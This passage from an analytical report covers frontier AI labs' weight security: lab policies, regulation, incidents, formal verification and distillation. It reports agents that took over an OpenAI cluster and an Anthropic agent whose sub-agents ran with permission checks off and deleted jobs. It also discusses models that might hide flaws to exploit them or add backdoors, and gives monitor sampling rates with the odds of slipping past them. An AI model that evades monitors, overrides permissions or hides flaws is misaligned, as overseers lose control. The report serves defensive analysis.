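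OpenAI is also adding automated checks that its security controls still work, and tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program has a reason to touch. Tripwires suit a weight store well because they can raise an alarm without recognising a particular method of attack. The testing agents also need limits, since the July intrusions began with a test of hacking ability.

Models can also help after a break-in, when responders have to reconstruct what happened from huge logs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hugging Face's security team tried this in July, first with two commercial models, Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a responder studying an attack from someone carrying one out.

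The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware. They used it to rebuild a timeline of about 17,600 events and determine that the intruder could have changed Hugging Face's private source code. Running the model locally kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving Hugging Face's systems.

The attacking models had run without the usual safeguards, while the defenders had to find a model that would help them in the middle of an emergency. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. In October, Anthropic expanded a similar programme to three levels of access, the lowest of which covers incident response and the study of malicious software. Anthropic tested the levels on 50 tasks from Irregular's CyScenarioBench:

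- Without special access, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task at the first prompt.
- At the lowest level, they blocked 46.
- At the middle level, for authorised attack testing, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

The results show that the lowest level remains restrictive on attack tasks, but not whether it would have accepted Hugging Face's logs. A company should test its access on old attack logs before it needs help.

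A frontier laboratory can run its own model without filters. But if that model is the suspected intruder, or the intruder controls the servers it runs on, the laboratory needs an alternative. An open-weight model on a separate machine would be less capable but easier to trust.

### Removing whole classes of flaws

A search for flaws can't show that none remain, however many it finds. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Go can rule out one large class, the memory errors that C and C++ allow. They do this partly by rejecting unsafe code before it runs and partly by checking the program as it runs. About two thirds of the 95 catalogued vulnerabilities that Anthropic listed publicly in November were memory errors. The share is high partly because many of the scanned projects use C or C++.

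Google's experience with Android suggests that a company can greatly reduce memory errors without rewriting all its old code. Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Changing the language of new code removed much of the problem because new code tends to contain the most undiscovered flaws.

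Rewriting old code is harder because the new version has to behave like the old one, including in undocumented ways that other programs rely on. Models are well suited to this work because they can translate the code and then compare how the two versions respond to millions of inputs. In 2024, the American defence research agency DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR to automate translation from C to Rust.

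Memory-safe languages don't prevent every flaw. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its protections where they need direct control of memory, and Anthropic's list includes a memory error in Firecracker, Amazon's Rust software for running small virtual machines. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the flaws Anthropic found, and neither was a memory error. One let an outsider send commands to a website's database, and the other let an attacker forge a login session.

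Formal proof can rule out more kinds of flaws, but it takes much more work. The best-known example outside cryptography is seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2009, Australian researchers proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C met its specification. The project took about 20 person-years, including 11 for the proof itself. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, proving 10 million lines would take about 12,600 person-years, and probably more, because the parts of a large program interact in more ways.

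Models should considerably reduce the work of writing proofs. Because a proof checker verifies the result, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. People still have to get the specification right, which is easier for a small program.

A laboratory could therefore start with the few small programs whose failure would expose the weights, such as the one that enforces the egress limit or the one that decides who gets the decryption key. Gekker and colleagues likewise propose proving specific properties, for example that a system can't send data out without authorisation. The experts they consulted ranked research on getting AI to write secure code fifth in importance, four places above formal verification. Better code generation would help with all the code a laboratory writes from now on, and models already write much of its code.

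### When a model reviews its own guards

A model that looks for flaws in weight security needs to read the code and settings that protect the weights. If the model is misaligned, or if an attacker has planted instructions in a package it reviews, that access could help someone steal the weights. The laboratory can reduce this risk by giving the model a read-only copy of the code and settings on an isolated machine, without working credentials. Someone other than the model should approve each repair, because a model that can also change the code could add a backdoor.

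The resulting list of unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing. Anthropic publishes only a date and a hash for flaws it has not yet reported, which keeps them secret while letting it prove later that it had found them. A laboratory should guard its own list about as closely as its encryption keys, and repair flaws quickly to keep the list short.

The reviewer can also make mistakes. Outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they reviewed for Anthropic, but that figure includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers may never repair. It also can't show how many flaws the model missed. One way to estimate this is to have two models search the same code separately. If they find a and b flaws, and c of these are on both lists, the estimated total is

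N = (a × b) / c.

Suppose one model finds 80 flaws, the other finds 60, and 40 are on both lists. The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 40 = 120. Together the models have found 100 different flaws, so about 20 remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that flaws found by one model are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. Models with similar training will probably notice the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

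An attacker using the same model as the defender will probably miss the same flaws, but one using a newer or differently trained model may find them.

Separate searches often find the same flaws, as AISLE's and Anthropic's did in OpenSSL. Garrity found 18 flaws on Anthropic's ledger that already had patches when Anthropic reported them. An attacker is therefore likely to find flaws that a defender has already found, so repairing them promptly helps the defender and leaving them in a backlog is dangerous.

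Using models from different developers should reduce the shared blind spots. But sending the code to a rival's servers would expose it, so a laboratory may have to use open-weight models that are less capable than its own. Human reviewers judge code differently from models, but they can't read everything. Even with six firms helping, people had reviewed only 17 per cent of Anthropic's candidate flaws. Reviewers' time is best spent on the code closest to the weights and on repairs that a model has proposed.

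A model might also deliberately leave a flaw unreported in order to exploit it. A laboratory can test for this by planting flaws and checking whether the model reports them, though a capable model might recognise the planted ones. Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem for the properties they cover.

### The "limited window"

In an open letter on 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies called for a rapid improvement in cyber defences. The signatories included Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026) and Google (Crellin, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, 2026). They warned in the letter, published as OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", and they expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more common and sophisticated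 within months.

They urged organisations to treat defence as an emergency, second only to critical operations. They recommended using cheaper models for broad searches and frontier models for the hardest problems, and adding extra protections around systems that can't be patched without disrupting essential services. They also asked governments to pay for the defence of services that can't afford it, and AI companies to provide access, money and practical help.

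Defenders lose their head start as attackers gain comparable models. Open-weight models may match Mythos Preview by about April 2027, some seven months after the letter. States with their own frontier models may reach that level sooner.

Some security specialists doubt parts of this account. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic has published much more since then, including the ledger entries that Garrity used to criticise it. Advisers quoted by IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) thought the main difficulty was turning AI's abilities into working defences, which takes trained staff and sound basic security. The low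 repair counts support their view. Many of the open letter's signatories also have a commercial interest, because they sell the models and security services they recommend.

Garrity's main evidence against the alarm is that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities he traced to Anthropic. He concludes that frontier models have so far helped software makers more than attackers. But attackers exploit few published flaws of any kind. VulnCheck recorded about 500 newly exploited flaws in half a year, while the standard catalogue gained more than 93,000 entries by early November, which suggests that attackers exploit roughly 1 per cent of published flaws. At that rate, they would have exploited about four of the 442, so two is not unusually low.

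Such records also cover only the attacks that someone noticed and reported. If a state used a zero-day once, against one laboratory, the attack would probably not appear in them.

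## How well the laboratories are protected and what is asked of them

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to keep criminals away from their weights, but probably not a capable state's hackers, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing security reviews of both companies. Two unnamed people told the newspaper that the companies are at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the newspaper's account.

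Reuters could not confirm the newspaper's report, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, because outsiders can't check whether a control works or, in some cases, whether it exists. But reviewers without access can miss weaknesses as easily as protections. Even with full access to their own systems, OpenAI's staff took nine days this summer to discover that agents controlled one of them.

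Anthropic's own statements support much of the rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's reading of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), describes the report's appendix on weight security. According to the appendix, Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company puts sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together new zero-days out of scope, and adds that no frontier developer can yet stop them.

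RAND's SL3 should stop OC3 attackers, including a senior researcher who turns against the company. If Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders covers such a person, Anthropic does not claim to meet all of SL3 either. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, rates frontier companies in general at roughly SL3, so the public estimates differ by less than one level.

The evidence about OpenAI is more limited. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) treats the Hacktron break-in as a sign of how vulnerable frontier laboratories are, but the researchers never tested the defences around the weights.

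SL3 also protects less than it did when RAND defined it, because criminals have become faster. CyberScoop describes cases from Anthropic's September threat report involving groups linked to the criminal network ShinyHunters. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In July, OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours after the first alert to stop the tests, which would have been too slow to stop the three-hour attack.

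### Gaps Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and because attackers' models improve faster than its defences. The appendix lists ten controls, including egress limits. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which, so an outsider can't tell whether the egress limits, for example, work as intended.

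The company also monitors its own models unevenly. According to the blogger, one monitor checks all output of a certain kind from common agent tools. A second checks 25 per cent of consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that involves tools. If an agent took 100 actions of the last kind and the monitor sampled each one independently, the chance that it would check at least one is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, and it might still miss a problem in an action it checked.

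Nobody was logging an Anthropic employee's use of AI when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. A sub-agent that had copied files would have left no such sign. Anthropic says new controls would very likely have blocked the sub-agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use of sensitive clusters.

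Outside reviewers have looked at only part of this. A METR employee attacked the monitoring system for three weeks in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. METR later reviewed the chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call that work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. METR expects better terms in future. Nobody has published an independent test of Anthropic's weight store.

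Anthropic looks worse than its competitors partly because it publishes more, and a laboratory that publishes less may have the same gaps. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the company's disclosures alarming but was moderately reassured overall, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them.

### What the laboratories have promised

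Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

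The difference is largest for security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in force in early December, recommends protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model:

- models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons
- models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up

For the second kind, Anthropic itself promises to run ambitious security research projects, keep complete logs of its critical development work, and use AI systems to search those logs for threats, but it does not promise to reach SL4.

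In November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI research. It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. So Anthropic has reached the stage at which it thinks the industry should have roughly SL4 security, but its own protections don't cover the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

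Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument against one company pausing training on its own. It is weaker as an argument about security, because better protection for a company's weights helps that company whatever its rivals do. The argument applies to security only to the extent that security slows research. Anthropic does promise that if it is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development until it has a strong safety case.

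thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy leaves "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, because Anthropic decides for itself which safety arguments are good enough. That is largely right about releases, but the policy also added duties that outsiders can check. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. It must also publish security goals, which Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes as a "forcing function" to make departments work together. In April, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of launching ambitious security projects and replaced it with more detailed goals. The new goals will be a better test, because launching a project is an easy goal to meet.

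The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and also withholds information readers need to judge the risk. Since Anthropic says it has passed that threshold, its next heavily redacted report should trigger a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They will see almost everything, presumably including the caveats on the six controls, and have 30 days to comment publicly. They will read a description of the defences but will not try to break them.

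Other laboratories' promises differ mainly in how specific they are. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 called for stronger security once a model reached "High" capability in an area such as hacking. If a model reached "Critical" capability, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It has since rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking and released it, so the public has particular reason to ask which security standard OpenAI applied.

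The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matched dangerous capabilities to levels on RAND's scale: SL2 for models that greatly help with cyberattacks, SL3 for those that accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. These levels were recommendations, and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, made its own adoption of them depend partly on what other developers do.

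Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 said the company would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, restrict it to a few experts, and protect it from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". That wording allows Meta to omit protections it considers too expensive.

DeepSeek, the leading Chinese developer of open models, signed industry commitments in December 2024 that cover data and infrastructure security in general terms. It publishes the weights of its main models, so a thief would gain only from stealing models it had not yet released.

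| Laboratory and date of policy | Attacker it names | What triggers stronger security | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies in its own plans; SL4 as a recommendation to the industry | Ability to help make weapons or automate research | Published review of some risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed class | "High" or "Critical" capability | Third-party security audits |
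| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | RAND levels SL2 to SL4, as recommendations | Set levels of dangerous capability | Outside experts when the company sees fit |
| Meta, February 2025 | None | "High" or "critical" risk | Outside experts help identify threats |
| DeepSeek, December 2024 | None | None | None specified |

Laboratories revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. A promise to stop a particular class of attacker is more useful than a list of controls, because an outside tester can try to disprove it. Of the five laboratories, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind come close to making such a promise.

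### Thefts and leaks on record

In the best-known intrusion at an AI laboratory, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions, but no model weights. OpenAI told its employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The breach became public only in July 2024, after someone told the New York Times, which reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

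The Google case involved an insider, Linwei Ding, a software engineer who uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account between 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He copied text into a notes program on his work laptop and saved it as PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights. A few thousand pages of text would fit easily within any practical limit on outgoing data.

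The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 could use the model but did not get a copy of it. Anthropic responded quickly once it knew, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it learned of the access from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. The model was running on that route without the classifiers that block biological weapons requests.

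| Incident | What the person or agent obtained | Were weights taken? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | Files on chips and supercomputer software | None alleged |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of its technology | No, according to press reports |
| Meta, 2023 | A language model shared with researchers | Yes |
| Mistral, January 2024 | A model shared with early customers | Yes |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview | No, according to Anthropic |
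| OpenAI's own agents, July 2026 | Control of a cluster and 956 secrets | OpenAI has not said |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | Some internal code | None reported |

In both confirmed leaks of model weights, the developer had already given the file to people it did not control. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. The leaks show that every authorised copy is a risk, including the copies a laboratory sends to computing providers, but they do not show how well a laboratory protects weights it keeps to itself.

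### What governments require

The American government has relied mostly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards could matter a great deal for weight security if they specify which attackers a company must be able to stop. Requiring only a documented security programme would probably change little, because every signatory is likely to have one already.

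An auditor would also need a standard to measure the laboratories against, and those from NIST, RAND and the SL5 Task Force are still unfinished. An auditor who starts work in January will have to choose among drafts or rely on general security standards.

The European Union has made weight security a legal duty through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that every current frontier model exceeds. The duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later.

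The law's requirement of "adequate" security is vague, so the EU published a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code must state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing, which is roughly the range of SL3. They must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused and has to show in some other way that it complies.

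California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. However, the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a government could steal a model and use it quietly without causing a reportable incident of this kind. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

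None of these laws sets a RAND level or orders anyone to test the defences. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that laboratories could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). A modest first step would be to require that every confirmed theft of frontier weights be reported, as the EU's code does, so that governments would at least know when a dangerous model had left its owner's control.

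### The dispute over SL5

Almost nobody defends weak security, but people disagree about whether laboratories should aim for SL5, when, and who should pay. Data centres are one expense that is hard to avoid. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a 2025 report that found the leading data centres open to theft and cheap sabotage. Edouard Harris, a co-author of the report, warned that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because their owners can't retrofit them to the required level. He and his colleagues thought the problem probably extended even to sites then under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project.

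Others conclude from the same facts that laboratories should start early. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) argues that secure buildings take years while models improve in months. If so, a laboratory that waits until it needs SL5 will not have it in time, and it may have to abandon the ordinary data centres it builds in the meantime. This is a strong reason to include the slow physical measures in new sites now, even for someone who doubts that SL5 will ever be necessary.

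Slower research may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of construction. Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening supply chains and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information, Mehta reports. These measures would slow the development of new models. A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a laboratory is L months ahead of a rival, stricter security slows its research by a share s, and the rival would otherwise steal its weights with a probability p each year. The laboratory loses 12s months of its lead each year by being careful, and an average of p × L months by being careless. The two losses are equal when

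p = 12s / L.

If the lead is six months and the slowdown is 10 per cent, p is 20 per cent. By this measure, a company that thinks theft is less likely than that would do better to accept the risk.

The calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do to everyone else, most of which the laboratory would not bear. Counting that harm would justify stricter security at a much lower probability of theft. A company also loses less of its lead to the slowdown if its rivals face the same rules. Both points favour a legal requirement over leaving the decision to each company, and they may help to explain why companies that warn about state attackers are not yet protected against them.

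Private companies may be unable to reach SL5 without a government's help. They can't see classified reports of what foreign agencies are planning, and Rosen wants the US government to share such assessments and its specialists. Companies also have limited powers to vet employees, as the SL5 Task Force found, and can't use the government's vetted chip makers for purely commercial work. But a laboratory can reduce access, remove unused software or install a hardware egress limit without anyone's permission, so the lack of government help is a good explanation for not having reached SL5 but not for being below SL3.

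The last objection is that state help can concentrate power. If only a few dozen people may work with the strongest model, inside a closed site that an intelligence agency helps guard, they and the agency gain a great deal of control over it. Fewer employees could notice and report misuse, and outside researchers would find it harder to study the model. A government that protects a laboratory may also expect a say in what the laboratory does.

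The objection has some force, since none of RAND's levels tries to stop an owner from misusing its own model. But poorly secured weights do not spread power fairly either, because they go to whoever is best at stealing them. Some of the same measures also protect against both theft and misuse by the owner. Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate research, developers restrict even their most privileged insiders, including the chief executive. Two-party approval and logs that no single person can delete guard against a spy as well as a director who wants to use the model secretly. Independent inspectors with security clearance could watch for both.

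A company could also apply SL5 narrowly, by keeping its strongest unreleased models in a small isolated facility and serving older ones from ordinary data centres with SL3 or SL4 protection. This would slow only the research that uses the strongest models. The slowdown would still matter, because those models help most with research, but it would be smaller than if the whole company were isolated.

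### Whether rivals need to steal weights at all

Some people doubt that protecting weights matters much, because a rival can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on answers it buys from the original. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic says seven laboratories in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu, have done this to its models since February. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also issued a warning in September.

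Distillation can be cheap. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and clearly improves a rival's model at coding, hacking or biology tasks. If each transcript had 20,000 tokens and the rival paid $25 per million tokens, 10,000 transcripts would cost $5,000. Large campaigns cost far more, but still very little compared with training a frontier model or running a state hacking operation.

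Anthropic's main defence is to make the transcripts less useful for training. Customers see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. For Fable 5, a smaller model also rewrites the comments that the main model makes between its actions. Anthropic tested these defences by training models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them.

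Even a successful distillation gives a rival much less than the weights would. The rival's model learns only from answers to the questions somebody asked, and it usually remains weaker than the original. Where classifiers block dangerous requests, it also gets few examples of the most dangerous abilities. It can't learn from models the laboratory hasn't released, which are often the strongest, whereas a thief who had the weights of one would have all of its abilities at once.

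Leaked know-how is a more serious alternative because it stays useful longer. Weights lose most of their value within a year or so, but a better training method can improve every later model. Know-how is also much harder to protect, because an engineer can remember a method and take it to a new employer. In RAND's July 2026 report on such secrets, experts worried most about human spying, and the Google case fits that worry.

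Someone who steals a training technique still needs the chips and money for a training run, while someone who steals weights needs only enough computing power to run the finished model. An attacker with plenty of chips might therefore prefer to steal the technique. A criminal group could hardly use it, and attackers with few chips might prefer the weights.

Blocking distillation makes theft more attractive, so a laboratory that does it should strengthen its other defences at the same time. Otherwise, customers who had been distilling its models against its rules may try to break in instead. Many of the measures that protect weights, such as dividing up the network and limiting what each employee can read, also protect know-how.
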